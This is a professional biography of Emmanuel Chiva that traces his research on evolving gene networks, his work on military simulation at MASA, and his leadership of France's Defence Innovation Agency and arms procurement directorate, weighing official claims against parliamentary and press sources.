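# Emmanuel Chiva: a professional biography

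## From biomathematics to military simulation, 1989–2018

Emmanuel Chiva, born in Paris in 1969, is a French biomathematician and former software executive. Before 2018 he spent two decades in companies that made simulation software for customers including the French defence ministry's arms procurement directorate. He was the first director of the Defence Innovation Agency, the ministry's office for new technology, from 2018 to 2022, and then ran the procurement directorate until 2025. Since March 2026 he has chaired and run ONERA, the national aerospace research centre.

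That directorate is the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), which buys the armed forces' equipment and manages the programmes that produce it. According to the DGA, General de Gaulle created it on 5 April 1961, and its task is to prepare the systems that the forces will receive five to thirty years later. It also funds research, which has long included simulation.

The French military uses simulation mostly to reduce costs and partly for secrecy. *L'usage des simulateurs au sein de l'armée française depuis 1945* (Regis, 2016), a staff-college paper, lists five uses: designing equipment, validating it, studying tactics, training people and helping commanders make decisions during an operation. One example is a shielded chamber at Bruz, in Brittany, where engineers feed artificial radar scenes to missile seekers. The official in charge told a newspaper that one test campaign there, lasting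 two to six months, was worth 2,000 sorties by a Rafale fighter. The chamber also lets engineers run tests they would rather not do in the open sky.

Chiva worked in military training, at first on constructive simulation, a type of war game in which officers give orders to units controlled by software. Its purpose is to train headquarters staff. A brigade staff can practise planning and reacting without a brigade in the field, provided the simulated battalions respond believably to orders. Otherwise, people have to steer the battalions by hand behind the scenes, and much of the saving is lost.

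### A thesis on evolving networks

Chiva entered the École normale supérieure de Fontenay–Saint-Cloud, a selective state school for future researchers and teachers, in 1989. During his studies he spent several periods at Harvard, working on epistemology and immunology. He received his doctorate in biomathematics from the University of Paris VI in 1996, with a thesis whose title describes a "connectionist and genetic" approach to interactions between genotype and phenotype, applied to the network through which proteins regulate one another.

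The genotype is an organism's inherited instructions, and the phenotype is its resulting traits and behavior. Predicting the phenotype from the genotype is hard because genes interact. A protein made from one gene may stimulate or shut down the production of several other proteins, so the effect of altering a gene depends on the state of everything connected to it.

With Philippe Tarroux, his co-author on a run of papers from 1994 to 1997, Chiva brought two techniques from artificial intelligence to this problem. One was the connectionist network, a set of simple units joined by weighted links, better known today as an artificial neural network. Here the units stand for proteins. A positive weight means that one protein stimulates another, a negative weight that it suppresses it. In the usual form of such a model the level of protein *i* at the next moment is

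x_i(t+1) = f( Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t) )

where x_j is the present level of protein *j*, w_ij is the strength of its influence on *i*, and f is a function that keeps the result within bounds. Run the equation repeatedly and the network may settle into a stable pattern, with some proteins abundant and others absent, or it may cycle.

The other technique was the genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. In its standard form, the programmer starts with a population of networks with random weights and writes each network's weights as a string, its genotype. Each network then runs and produces a pattern, its phenotype. The program scores how well the pattern meets the demands of an environment, copies the better networks into the next generation, mixes their strings and makes a few random changes. Because mutation changes the weights but selection depends on the pattern, a researcher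 can study how selecting for certain patterns changes the weights.

The first paper, given at a 1994 conference on evolutionary computation, presented a model of how the cell's regulation network evolves. A 1995 article in *Biological Cybernetics* examined such networks under complex environmental constraints, and a 1996 chapter dealt with how coregulated proteins, which the cell controls together, emerge. By 1997 Chiva and Tarroux had moved on to vision, with a neural model of how the eye searches a scene.

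The English version of the DGA's official biography, *Emmanuel Chiva*, describes his doctorate as being in "biomathematics and artificial intelligence". That fairly describes his method, though his subject was the cell. He brought the same way of thinking to his business career. In 2001 he co-wrote a conference paper on what complex systems theory could contribute to operational simulation, where the behaviour of a platoon under fire, like that of a cell, is hard to infer from its parts.

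### From video games to SCIPIO

Chiva began his business career in 1997 at Mathématiques Appliquées SA (MASA), a Paris company that opened that year. *Des mathématiques pour conquérir le monde* (Heintz and Chevrier, 2001) records the company's early history as its chief executive, Bruno Heintz, told it to a management seminar in November 2000. Heintz and his partner Jean-Marc Oury had toured the laboratories of the École polytechnique, the École normale and Jussieu, the Paris VI campus, looking for researchers who felt out of place in academic life. Heintz said that purists in both mathematics and computing had little respect for people who combined the two. Chiva, a *normalien* with a new Paris VI doctorate on evolving networks, fits this description closely, though Heintz did not mention him.

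By the time of the seminar, the parent company had about sixty researchers and almost as many developers, and had set up subsidiaries in biotechnology, online video games and interactive television. It made games partly to advertise its abilities. Games were visible to the public, failure would do little harm, and success in a market reputed to be difficult would show customers, especially American ones, that MASA could write good software.

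Heintz presented DirectIA, one of the company's main technologies, as a way of adapting an object to its user, such as a game that adjusted to the player's level or a television channel built around a viewer's interests. Its models were supposed to represent motivations. Oury told the seminar that the company did not yet understand very well how the models worked.

None of the three subsidiaries was devoted to defence, but MASA had already delivered military work by then. The DGA described the project in a 2012 project sheet, writing that the modelling of human behaviour was the weak point of simulation at the end of the 1990s. In March 1999, MASA submitted an unsolicited proposal to model combatants with the technology it was using in games and training. The DGA opened a consultation in June to check whether anyone else had an equivalent, and awarded MASA a contract in January 2000. The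 demonstrator was ready that September.

The aim was to find out whether game technology could simulate the collective behaviour of a mechanised combat platoon, a small infantry unit that fights with its armoured vehicles. The DGA acknowledged several difficulties. MASA had no experience of defence. A realistic demonstrator had to combine doctrine, weapon systems and the human factor, and the behaviours had to be easy to change later. Models of human behaviour were also hard to validate. The work had a deadline because its results were meant for SCIPIO, the French Army's command-post training simulation, which was itself on a tight schedule.

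The DGA judged that the work removed the technical obstacle within months and gave "excellent" realism in how combatants moved over terrain and coordinated with one another. This judgement calls for some caution, because the DGA issued the sheet as a "success story" to illustrate the value of its research budget and gave no test scores. What happened to the technology afterwards is better evidence of its quality.

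When armies buy technology from the games industry, the more familiar approach is to adapt a finished game. Regis describes two French examples, an infantry trainer built from *Ghost Recon* and a cavalry one from *Operation Flashpoint*. Such games are cheap, attractive and easy to learn, but their designers put enjoyment ahead of accurate weapon effects. An instructor who gives a simulated soldier a rocket launcher may find that it does no more damage than the basic weapon, because nobody modelled the difference. With MASA, the DGA instead bought the engine that generated behaviour, and specialists from the DGA and the army worked alongside the company. Regis, writing about software for planning operations, also supports the DGA's original diagnosis that the enemy's behaviour and choice of action matter far more than the graphics.

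MASA still did some work for the consumer market. In 2001 it released *Conflict Zone*, a real-time strategy game, with the publisher Ubisoft.

Chiva founded and developed the company's military simulation division and became one of its public voices. He reported on DirectIA at a NATO meeting in 2002, with results from the reconstruction of a tactical exercise, and spoke at a NATO workshop in The Hague in 2004 about the move from video games to war games. In another 2004 paper, he and Stéphane Delorme discussed the performance of "motivational command agents" in a command-post training simulation. A 2005 paper extended the approach to crowds, for training in urban crisis management.

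In a 2003 chapter for a handbook of game programming, Chiva and his colleagues called their architecture "motivational graphs". One co-author, Jean-Yves Donnart, had published with Jean-Arcady Meyer in 1994 on a related technique, the hierarchical classifier system, which organises if-then rules into levels. Sevin and Thalmann (2005) used that technique to build a model of virtual humans, which illustrates how motivation can drive a simulated character.

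Each motivation in their model has its own hierarchy of rules. An internal variable, such as hunger, records the character's state and changes as actions take effect, so eating reduces hunger. The variable feeds a motivation, which activates behaviours that could satisfy it, and these lead to specific actions, including walking to the right place. Information from the surroundings also feeds into this process. All the motivations run in parallel, and the design allows for compromise and opportunism. A character who is hungry and a little thirsty might therefore walk past a bakery to a café that serves both food and drink.

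A soldier who has to advance and also stay alive faces a similar problem, and may do better on a long route behind a wall than on a short one across open ground. A fixed script would handle this only if the programmer had foreseen the wall. This example illustrates the general approach, and DirectIA's own rules for a platoon may have been quite different. The two systems share a researcher and a vocabulary, which shows only that they are related.

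Heintz told the seminar that MASA could give its software a reserve of varied responses to environments defined in advance, but could not yet make it produce wholly new behaviour. No arrangement of motivations removed this limit. It is a serious restriction for a war game, because a real enemy's most valuable move is often one that the model does not include.

The DGA recorded that the results went directly into SCIPIO. It described SCIPIO as a programme with its own timetable, to which MASA contributed behaviour modelling. Some accounts of Chiva's career therefore probably overstate the company's share when they say MASA developed SCIPIO in 2001. *War-Game Simulation Software*, a Mobility Engineering Tech notice about MASA's products, dates SCIPIO's operational use at the army's command-post training centre from 2006, almost six years after the demonstrator. By then the system was running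 on early versions of SWORD, MASA's constructive simulation package.

The army chose SWORD for SOULT, the programme that was to replace SCIPIO and, gradually, JANUS, an American war game that France had adapted to its own equipment. Training centres and regiments received SWORD from 2016, and two French artillery battalions were still exercising with it in 2024, according to Shephard's *MASA blends the virtual and constructive in French Army artillery experiment* (2024). The army has kept SWORD for years, so it presumably finds the product useful, even allowing for the supplier's publicity. In SWORD, "artificial intelligence" meant units that act according to army doctrine validated by subject-matter experts, not a system that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data.

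### What Chiva founded

Heintz and Oury, not Chiva, founded MASA. They started it with about ten million francs borrowed from private lenders and, by their own account, worked alone as a pair. Heintz had already founded, run and sold another firm, Ecobilan. Chiva joined MASA in its first year and rose to deputy managing director and then executive vice-president. He can take credit for building its military division, which was a considerable achievement.

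In 2007 Chiva helped to found HPC Project, later called SILKAN, in which he was a partner. It specialised in high-performance computing, embedded technologies and simulation. The MASA papers had been about how a simulated soldier or commander should decide, but he was now writing with Richard Roll about simulating "hyper-crises", and in 2009 about what high-performance simulation could contribute to anticipating events.

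SILKAN, Chiva's own company, in turn formed AGUERIS as a joint venture with CMI Defence, the Belgian maker of armoured-vehicle turrets that now trades as John Cockerill Defence. AGUERIS provided operational simulation and training for weapon-system operators, so its customers were crews more than headquarters staffs. Chiva was its deputy managing director for strategy and development from April 2015 to August 2018.

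The DGA's official account, *Emmanuel Chiva*, issued after he became the agency's head in 2022, makes a much grander claim. The French text states that he "founded and managed thirteen" small and medium-sized firms in artificial intelligence and military simulation, and the English text gives the same number. Neither names the firms. SILKAN is certainly one of them and AGUERIS arguably is, which leaves at least eleven unidentified.

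Subsidiaries might account for part of the difference. MASA created one in 1999 and two in 2000, planned two more for 2001, and later had branches in North America and Asia. SILKAN may have had its own. But Heintz said that two former executives of Havas Interactive ran the games subsidiary, and nothing connects Chiva with the founding of any of these subsidiaries. A generous count of every legal entity in which he held some office could perhaps reach thirteen, but "founded and managed" would not accurately describe his role in most of them.

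Other details suggest that the DGA's communications staff wrote the biography loosely. The English text credits him with more than twenty-five papers "on innovation", but most of what he published before 2015 concerned simulation or biology. The number thirteen is therefore an unconfirmed claim by his employer. He did co-found one company, build the defence business of another and help to run a third, all in the same small market. This solid industrial career gave him direct experience of selling to the ministry as a small supplier.

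### Reservist, adviser, blogger

Chiva joined the naval reserve in 2007. He reached the rank of *capitaine de vaisseau*, equivalent to naval captain, and advised the Navy's general staff on new technology, including artificial intelligence.

In 2013–2014 he attended the national session on armaments and the defence economy at the Institut des hautes études de défense nationale (IHEDN), a state institute where officers, officials and business people study defence policy together. He was then an academic adviser to the institute for three years. According to the DGA, he was also vice-president of the alumni association of the advanced armaments course for three years, and sat on the scientific council of the Gendarmerie nationale, the military force that polices much of France.

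He was more prominent in the industry itself, where he chaired the research, technology and innovation committee of GICAT, the trade association of French land-defence and security manufacturers, between 2014 and 2018. For most of that time he was an AGUERIS executive, so he represented the sector while selling into it. This was normal for a trade association, but it meant that by 2018 he knew the procurement system chiefly from the suppliers' side, and his main experience within the forces came from the reserve.

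In 2015 he started a blog on technological innovation in defence, VMF214, which shares its name with a US Marine fighter squadron of the Second World War. His printed articles also shifted from simulation towards how armed forces acquire new technology. In a paper for the IHEDN, prepared in collaboration with the Eisenhower School in Washington, he examined how to support defence innovation in Europe and the United States while budgets were falling. In June 2018 he published an article on DIUx, the office that the Pentagon had opened to bring commercial technology into the American forces.

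Less than three months later he was running a comparable office, the new Defence Innovation Agency. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, appointed him director from 1 September 2018. SD Québec's *Artificial intelligence expert gets top job at French defense innovation agency* (2018) described him as a specialist in artificial intelligence and training simulation. He gave up the blog when he joined the ministry.

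## Building the Defence Innovation Agency, 2018–2022

By 2018 the DGA had decades of experience in buying submarines and fighters, but it was slow to take up ideas that appeared after a programme had begun. Its strict, long-term planning kept spending under control and limited risk, as Tiegna and Haye explained to the French parliament in *Les lois de programmation militaire et l'innovation* (2023), but it left little room for anything new.

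Promising work also tended to stall between the laboratory and the factory. Engineers grade a technology's readiness on a scale from 1 to 9. Below level 4, researchers work on it, and above level 6, a company can usually see how to build a prototype. In between, it is too applied for researchers and too risky for companies, so few people want to fund it. Tiegna and Haye blamed the problem on a shortage of money and staff and a culture that avoided risk.

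The other reason for change was the speed of civilian research. In "Nous visons les entreprises qui ont un potentiel dual", a December 2020 interview with the French industrial weekly *L'Usine Nouvelle*, Chiva said that video games drove the development of graphics processors and the car industry that of electric propulsion, and that the ministry could not go faster than either. Its job was to adapt the results. For example, an electric car designed for European motorways would be poorly suited to northern Mali, where the roads are rough and there is nowhere to charge it.

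Florence Parly announced the Defence Innovation Agency in March 2018 and opened it on 1 September. She put it inside the DGA, under the DGA's head, Joël Barre, and gave it no legal autonomy. The agency was supposed to coordinate innovation across the whole ministry. Chiva liked to compare it to a conductor, who does not play every instrument. It had 83 staff at the end of 2019, drawn from the forces, the DGA and the ministry's administration.

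Parly wanted someone from business rather than a member of the corps of armament engineers, the state engineers who traditionally fill the DGA's senior posts. "He knows defence, he knows business, he knows innovation," she said, in Valpolini's translation in *Emmanuel Chiva appointed director of the newly created French Defence Innovation Agency*. Chiva knew the ministry as a supplier but had never run a government office. He now had to change the DGA's habits from a position below its head. His successor, Patrick Aufort, was an engineer-general of the armament corps.

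### What the billion euros counted

Published figures for the agency's budget differ because they cover different spending. Defense News reported in September 2018 that Parly had set a budget of €1 billion for the agency. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation, the agency would gradually receive €100 million a year, as part of a wider rise in research and development spending from €730 million to €1 billion from 2022.

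The second account is more reliable. The €1 billion was the target for "upstream studies", the budget line for research that prepares future weapons. The DGA would have funded much of this research without the agency. The €720 million sometimes given as the agency's starting budget is almost certainly the same budget line before the increase.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about €720–730 million | Annual upstream-study budget before the planned rise |
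| 2018 | €765 million | New commitments to defence innovation |
| 2019 | €890 million | New commitments to defence innovation |
| 2019 | €733 million | Payments, including those on earlier contracts |
| 2020 | €821 million | Annual upstream-study budget |
| 2022 | €1 billion | Annual upstream-study budget |

The figures for commitments and payments come from the first annual report of the Agence de l'innovation de défense, *Innovation de défense Bilan d'activités 2019*. In its editorial, Chiva wrote that commitments had risen by 20% with no extra staff, but the totals he gave show a rise of 16%, from €765 million to €890 million. The think tank IRIS (2020) gave a broader total, estimating French spending on defence research and technology at about €1.3 billion in 2020.

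Most of the money still went to its traditional recipients. Of the 2019 commitments, €301 million went to aircraft and missiles and €152 million to nuclear deterrence. Tiegna and Haye found that eight large groups received 70% of upstream-study credits, with Thales alone receiving 27%. When the budget line reached €1 billion in 2022, the Sénat (2021) agreed that the government had kept its promise but questioned whether the ministry would manage to use the additional credits.

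### From a proposal to a trial

Planned research starts from a military need. Officers and DGA engineers work out what the forces will lack in ten or twenty years, and the ministry pays companies, usually large ones, to develop the missing technology. The agency ran such projects with the DGA, including early work on the Franco-German-Spanish combat aircraft and VMAX, a hypersonic glider.

Open innovation starts with something that already exists, or nearly exists, outside the ministry's plans. The agency looks for a military use for it and tries to get it to users quickly. Chiva had a small team that went "hunting and fishing" in incubators and at trade fairs, including cosmetics fairs, because skin treatments might help people with severe burns. The team came across SEAir, which made retractable foils for semi-rigid boats, and Chiva said in 2020 that a special forces craft would carry them.

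In 2019 the agency set up a single online portal where anyone could submit a proposal. It received 525 that year: 332 from companies, 141 from the ministry's own personnel, 28 from academic institutions and 24 from private individuals. Staff assessed each one against a list of criteria, looked for a plausible use and checked the firm's finances with the DGA's industrial affairs service. Each proposal also needed a sponsor in the forces or another service who was willing to try it. The agency approved 142 of the 525 proposals.

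The support available for an idea depended on who proposed it. A soldier or civilian employee could get technical help and money for a prototype under a scheme dating from 1988, and the agency could move the best of these projects to its Innovation Défense Lab. A university team could apply to ASTRID, a research programme that the agency ran with the national research agency, and then to a follow-up programme for developing the results further. A company could receive a subsidy through RAPID, a scheme for technology with both civilian and military uses, or sign a contract with the agency. More than half of the 122 open-innovation projects that the agency approved in 2019 came through RAPID, which predated the agency.

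In 2019, innovators told the agency that slow contracting was holding them back. The DGA assigned the agency a team of buyers, who wrote a standard contract for mock-ups, demonstrators and prototypes and aimed to sign within three weeks of selection. The Lab, which had about fifteen people and premises outside the usual military sites, then ran trials with the intended users. Of its 32 projects in 2019, eleven were prototypes, nine were demonstrators and nine were mock-ups.

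The pandemic gave Chiva a chance to test the system at speed. On 19 March 2020, two days after the lockdown began, the agency invited proposals against Covid-19 and offered €10 million in total. It received 2,584, with funding requests totalling €1.15 billion. He described the procedure to deputies that June, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Emmanuel Chiva* (2020). A first team rejected 82% of the proposals for not meeting the basic criteria. A second analysed the rest, a third refined the intended uses and gave final approval, and a fourth handled the contracts. A decision took five days on average, and the agency signed its first contract on 31 March.

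It kept 37 projects, or 1.4% of the total. About a third came from the ministry's own personnel.

One of the 37 was a mobile machine for PCR tests, which detect a virus by copying its genetic material. Its maker, BforCure, had received ministry support since 2013, through ASTRID, the follow-up programme and then RAPID. The Covid call funded the next stage, preparing for industrial production, with a grant that a deputy at the hearing put at €1.8 million. Chiva also envisaged the military using the machine to detect contamination aboard ships and at bases abroad. He reasonably cited BforCure as proof that planned and open research support each other. The case also shows how much of the agency's early success rested on schemes it had inherited, since the ministry had backed the company for five years before the agency opened.

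### Buying into companies

Young companies need more than prototype contracts to survive. Chiva told the deputies that French defence firms had trouble raising money because investors worried about ethics and, above all, about their image. He cited the case of Photonis, a supplier whose financing had become a public concern. He argued that the ministry could have foreseen the difficulty if it had been party to the shareholders' agreement.

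The ministry already had one fund, Definvest, for small firms critical to defence. It held €50 million in 2020 and €100 million by 2022. In December 2020 Chiva launched another, the Defence Innovation Fund, with €200 million from the ministry. It was for companies with an established civilian market and a technology the forces might want, in fields such as quantum technology, artificial intelligence, energy and materials. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, manages both funds.

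In 2021 the agency added a unit to find such firms. In its first year, the unit listed more than 400 start-ups and chose eleven for joint development. The approach was to buy a stake and take a seat on the board without taking control. Officials thought that taking control would be predatory and would confine the company to a defence market too small to sustain it. Tiegna and Haye saw a drawback in this approach, since a shareholder without control has to accept the company's decisions, and the company may well put civilian customers first.

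### Red Team Défense

In December 2019 the ministry sought an operator for Red Team Défense, a programme to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060 with the help of science fiction writers. Twelve organisations applied, and Paris Sciences et Lettres, a university, ran it. More than 600 people volunteered, although Chiva had expected about twenty.

He justified the idea by saying that, on the eve of the Second World War, the Los Alamos team had drawn on the novelist Robert Heinlein for the concept of nuclear deterrence. This account is doubtful because Los Alamos opened only in 1943. The better argument is that a novelist can start from a break in current trends, whereas planners tend to extend them.

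In the programme, writers and illustrators proposed a future, scientists examined whether it was coherent, and officers considered what it would demand of the forces. In *Barbaresques 3.0*, one of the first scenarios the ministry published, people uprooted by climate change form a pirate nation at sea and threaten the French spaceport at Kourou, which by then has a space elevator. Defending a fixed and very valuable site against an enemy with no territory is a serious planning problem, even though the elevator is fanciful.

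The team produced three seasons of scenarios, only some of which are public. A programme called RADAR took over in 2024. It also has participants from varied backgrounds, and it works on responses as well as threats.

Public evidence that a scenario changed a decision is thin. The ministry intended the scenarios to inform its choice of research priorities, but any such influence would be hard to trace. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, dated the revival of military foresight from 2022 in its *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées* and credited the chief of the defence staff and the head of the DGA, although Red Team had by then been running for more than a year. Red Team did bring the agency publicity. Chiva valued publicity, and by his own count had made about 300 media appearances by June 2020.

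### Artificial intelligence and French suppliers

In the title of an article for the *Revue Défense Nationale* in May 2019, Chiva called artificial intelligence an engine of French defence innovation. Parly had presented the ministry's policy on the subject a month earlier. In July 2019 the agency took in a new unit, led by the academic Michaël Krajecki, to coordinate that policy. The ministry had seven priorities for AI: decision support, collaborative combat, cyber defence and influence, logistics and maintenance, intelligence, robotics and autonomy, and administration and health. The largest project, ARTEMIS, was to give the forces their own infrastructure for processing large amounts of data, with early uses in intelligence, aircraft maintenance and the analysis of cyber threats.

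The uses that Chiva promoted mostly helped people read and make decisions. In June 2020 he praised WaKED-Co, which sorted scientific papers on Covid-19 and which he thought could also serve open-source intelligence, and ONADAP, a project to model the health of hospital staff and anticipate the spread of the virus. That December he warned that terrorist groups were already using cheap technology such as drones and 3D printing. His main worry was missing a fast-moving development that an adversary then picked up.

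Parly, the minister, set the rule on control of weapons in her April 2019 speech, when she ruled out leaving life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. Ethics was also one of the four main issues in the coordination unit's plan, and the ministry produced a discussion paper on it that December. Chiva said little about the subject in his main public statements of 2020. When a deputy asked him in June what the agency had learned from an experiment with AI-equipped drone swarms, he replied that the results would feed into mock-ups and help to assess the threat, but he did not discuss who would decide to fire.

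In December 2021 Chiva co-wrote an article with Yvon Erhel and Emmanuel Gardinetti on the "augmented soldier", about technologies that improve a combatant's performance. The ministry was already funding such research. The MAIA project at the ISAE-SUPAERO engineering school built a brain–machine interface that predicts when a pilot under severe stress will fail to notice an audible alarm. Researchers tested it in flight, as a step towards a cockpit that adapts to the pilot's state of mind.

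He was more outspoken about suppliers. La Tribune headlined its November 2021 interview with him *Notre objectif est de garder les startups en France* ("Our aim is to keep start-ups in France"), and in February 2022 he and Jean-Baptiste Colas published an article on sovereignty subtitled "innovate or perish". He reasoned that a foreign owner could put a critical technology out of France's reach. For the Covid call, the agency had looked into who owned each applicant and whether production could take place in France, but it did not require firms to stay.

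In March 2019 the agency tested ground robots at the army's urban combat training centre, and after a European competition it ordered five "mules", robots that carry loads for infantry. The press reported that an Israeli company had beaten an Estonian and a French one. At the 2020 hearing, two deputies demanded an explanation, and one called the choice a mistake. Chiva replied that the winner was a wholly French firm that would assemble Israeli components in France, much as a computer maker uses Chinese parts. He therefore considered a supplier French if it was French-owned and assembled its products in France, and he accepted foreign components, at least in a trial.

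### Did trials lead to purchases?

Parliament took an early interest in whether the agency's work would lead to equipment in use. In July 2019, *Innovation de défense*, a report by the senators Perrin and Guérini (2019), called in its subtitle for getting beyond the fashion for innovation. A year later, IRIS acknowledged major changes but judged that results were still far from matching the ambition.

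Companies also had complaints. At the 2020 hearing, the deputy Sereine Mauborgne described a small air-purification firm that had struggled to get a trial from the agency and the DGA. Chiva answered that the counter was still taking shape at the time and that the project had needed a military sponsor. The agency signed a contract with the firm in May 2020. When *L'Usine Nouvelle* told him that innovative firms such as the drone maker Parrot found the ministry hard to work with, he said he was surprised, because the agency met with them and was considering how to use their technology. He did not say whether those meetings had led to orders.

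His fuller defence was that buying in quantity was not the agency's job. He told the deputies that after selecting a project, the agency did the preparatory work, reduced the risk and passed the work on so that the ministry or another public body could place large orders. He had intended the five robots, for instance, to show what kind of mule the army needed, not to be the first batch of a series. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest step to the organisation whose caution had led Parly to create the agency.

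Judging by the numbers, few projects got that far. By early 2022 the agency had received about 2,500 proposals and accepted 950, which Tiegna and Haye took as a sign that innovators knew about the agency. They still saw the move from laboratory to industrial product as the central problem. They found that medium-sized firms fared badly because they were too small for the DGA's large programmes and too big for an agency that had first concentrated on start-ups. They praised the work against drones, where the agency's call for projects, army experiments, laser research and a European project ran at the same time.

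Under Aufort, the Agence de l'innovation de défense reported that in 2022 it had supported 17 projects up to the deployment of a first capability, and that it had nearly overcome the difficulty of scaling up. It approved more than 170 new open-innovation projects that year. In 2025, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ouverture*, 18 projects were scaled up and the agency supported 158 new ones. These figures suggest a success rate of roughly one in ten, but they can't give an exact rate because most projects that reach users in a given year began earlier.

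That would be respectable for a venture investor, who expects most investments to fail, but it is harder on a small company that has spent two years on a trial and needs an order to survive. Institut Montaigne (2023), a Paris think tank, asked the agency to support firms beyond the seed stage and urged the ministry to buy more widely. By then Chiva was in charge of the purchasing, having become head of the DGA in July 2022.

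## Running French arms procurement, 2022–2025

President Macron appointed Chiva head of the DGA at the end of July 2022, as proposed by the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu. The Ministère des Armées' *Nominations à la Direction Générale de l’Armement* (2022) announced the appointment on 29 July. At his first hearing in the post, transcribed in Theatrum Belli's *Audition d’Emmanuel CHIVA, DGA* (2022), Chiva gave the date as 28 July. This difference may be why his biographies disagree on the date.

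The DGA employed more than 10,000 people and had ten test centres. Its head shares control of the forces' equipment budget with the chief of the defence staff, oversees the development of France's nuclear weapons systems, steers the defence industry and supports arms exports.

Chiva was a civilian running the DGA, whose armament engineers are military officers. His predecessor, Joël Barre, was an engineer-general. The ministry paired Chiva with another engineer-general, Thierry Carlier, who had directed missile and deterrence programmes and took charge of daily operations. Chiva told deputies that the engineers should remain military because their status gave them legitimacy with the forces, and admitted that this might sound paradoxical from a civilian.

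Chiva thought he brought a different attitude to risk. In OpexNews' *Si nous ratons un virage technologique, il sera difficile de le rattraper*, an interview from his first year, he said the ministry should bet on early technologies and tolerate more failure. He observed that soldiers took risks every day but the services supporting them did not always.

One of Chiva's early appointments drew criticism. He dropped the post of deputy for modernisation, because he meant to lead that work himself, and created a post for strategic anticipation. He gave the new post to Ludovic Chaker, a China specialist and former adviser to Macron who had worked on Red Team. The left-wing deputy Aurélien Saintoul asked what qualified Chaker for the job. Chiva answered that his own teams had worked with Chaker, and that Chaker's link with the president was not the reason for the appointment.

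### What the war economy required

In June 2022 Macron said that France should enter a "war economy". Chiva told deputies this meant that industry should be able to speed up if a major conflict came, not that France was at war. That September the ministry and the industry's associations agreed on five areas of work: arms programme management; subcontractors and stocks; labour; regulations; and protection against cyberattack and sabotage.

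The effort concentrated on weapons already in production. Chiva told an Assemblée nationale hearing on 2 May 2023 that research and development takes a certain time whatever the state does, but a factory can raise its output (*Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Emmanuel Chiva*, 2023).

His usual example was the Caesar, a truck-mounted howitzer made by Nexter. In May 2023 he said that production had risen from four a month to eight, and that the time from order to delivery had fallen from 30 months to 17. At another Assemblée nationale hearing on 17 October (*Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Emmanuel Chiva*, 2023), he said that Nexter would reach eight a month by the end of 2024 and had already cut the delivery time to 15 months. In May he had apparently presented a target as already met, at least for the monthly rate.

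The figures for Mistral, a short-range anti-aircraft missile, are more consistent. By May 2023 MBDA had doubled production to 40 a month, and in June 2025 Chiva said production had quadrupled since 2022. If he was using the same starting point, it had reached about 80 a month.

Increasing shell production was harder. Saintoul said in June 2025 that Forges de Tarbes, which makes shell bodies, was producing 45,000 a year against a goal of several hundred thousand. Chiva replied that deliveries had almost doubled in a year. Both statements can be true if the factory was improving but still far from its goal.

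He also wanted the forces to ask for less. The DGA, the defence staff and the manufacturers began reviewing each new programme to find the most expensive functions and decide whether they were worth the cost and the delay. When a deputy asked in May 2023 whether it made sense to fire a €350,000 missile at a €3,000 drone, Chiva said that the DGA was comparing guns, missiles and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, for use against drones. By October 2025 the DGA was working with the army on Proteus, a 20-millimetre anti-drone gun.

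In two calls for projects, Colibri and Larinae, the DGA specified little more than the effect it wanted. Colibri called for a weapon that could stop an armoured threat five kilometres away, and Larinae for one that could do so at fifty. Each weapon had to be cheap, quick to deliver and easy to learn, but the DGA did not say whether it should be one drone, a swarm or something else. Chiva said this surprised the manufacturers. He accepted that nobody could buy a nuclear submarine this way.

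### The 2024–2030 programming law

Chiva's staff and the defence staff worked on the new military programming law from the summer of 2022. In May 2023, Chiva gave deputies the main equipment figures, with some overlap between categories. The law came into force in August 2023 and set France's defence needs at €413 billion over seven years, compared with €295 billion in the previous law.

| Purpose | Amount, 2024–2030 | Change from the previous law |
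|---|---|---|
| All equipment | €268 billion | |
| About sixty major programmes | about €100 billion | |
| Munitions | €16 billion | up 45% |
| Innovation | €10 billion | |
| Drones | €5 billion | doubled |
| Cyber operations and defence | €4 billion | up 300% |

Even this larger budget did not cover everything, so Lecornu moved some weapons deliveries from 2030 towards 2035, on the advice of the DGA and the defence staff. The delay made room for new equipment and protected spending on fuel, maintenance and training.

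The law also gave the state new powers to make manufacturers hold stocks of materials and components, to make them complete defence orders before civilian ones, and to requisition goods or services in a crisis. The deputy Delphine Lingemann reported that suppliers in her constituency were worried about compensation and about their civilian customers. Chiva answered that requisition was for exceptional circumstances. He made more use of the power over stocks, and by the end of September 2025 the ministry had ordered seven large groups, including MBDA, Airbus and Dassault, to hold stocks. He argued that these orders also helped subcontractors, because they made the large groups buy ahead.

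Chiva told deputies that as an entrepreneur he would have dreamed of a seven-year business plan. Manufacturers, however, can borrow against a signed contract but not against a programming law, and the complaints that followed were mostly about contracts.

### Orders, payments and the manufacturers' complaint

Parliament sets two limits on the equipment budget each year. Commitment authorisations limit the value of the contracts that the state may sign. Payment credits limit the cash it may pay out, much of it for contracts from earlier years. Suppose that the DGA orders ten radars at €10 million each in 2024, pays a small advance and takes delivery over the next three years:

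| Year | Commitment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €100 million | €10 million |
| 2025 | 0 | €20 million |
| 2026 | 0 | €30 million |
| 2027 | 0 | €40 million |

In 2024 a minister can announce a €100 million order although the manufacturer has received only a tenth of the money. In 2027 the manufacturer gets its largest payment but may have no new work. High commitments or payments can therefore hide a manufacturer's shortage of cash or new orders.

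The gap between the limits on commitments and payments widened during Chiva's tenure. For 2024, the equipment budget provided just over €24 billion in commitments and just over €16 billion in payments. The 2026 budget bill proposed €47 billion in commitments and €23 billion in payments. A commitment authorisation only permits the state to sign contracts, so a large total does not guarantee that they will be signed in the same year.

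Orders came late in 2025. Parliament had brought down the government in December 2024 and did not pass a budget until February, so the DGA could not sign new contracts before March. The government also held back €1.3 billion of the payment credits as a reserve. After three years of speeches urging them to produce more, companies told deputies at the Paris Air Show in June they were worried about the pace of orders.

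At an Assemblée nationale hearing on 25 June 2025, Chiva said that companies panicked every year because negotiations on the big contracts finished in December (*Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Emmanuel Chiva*, 2025). New orders had reached €3 billion by the end of May, down from €4 billion a year earlier, but he expected them to be €1 billion ahead of 2024 by the end of August. The DGA had also paid out €10 billion since January, €1 billion more than at the same point in 2024.

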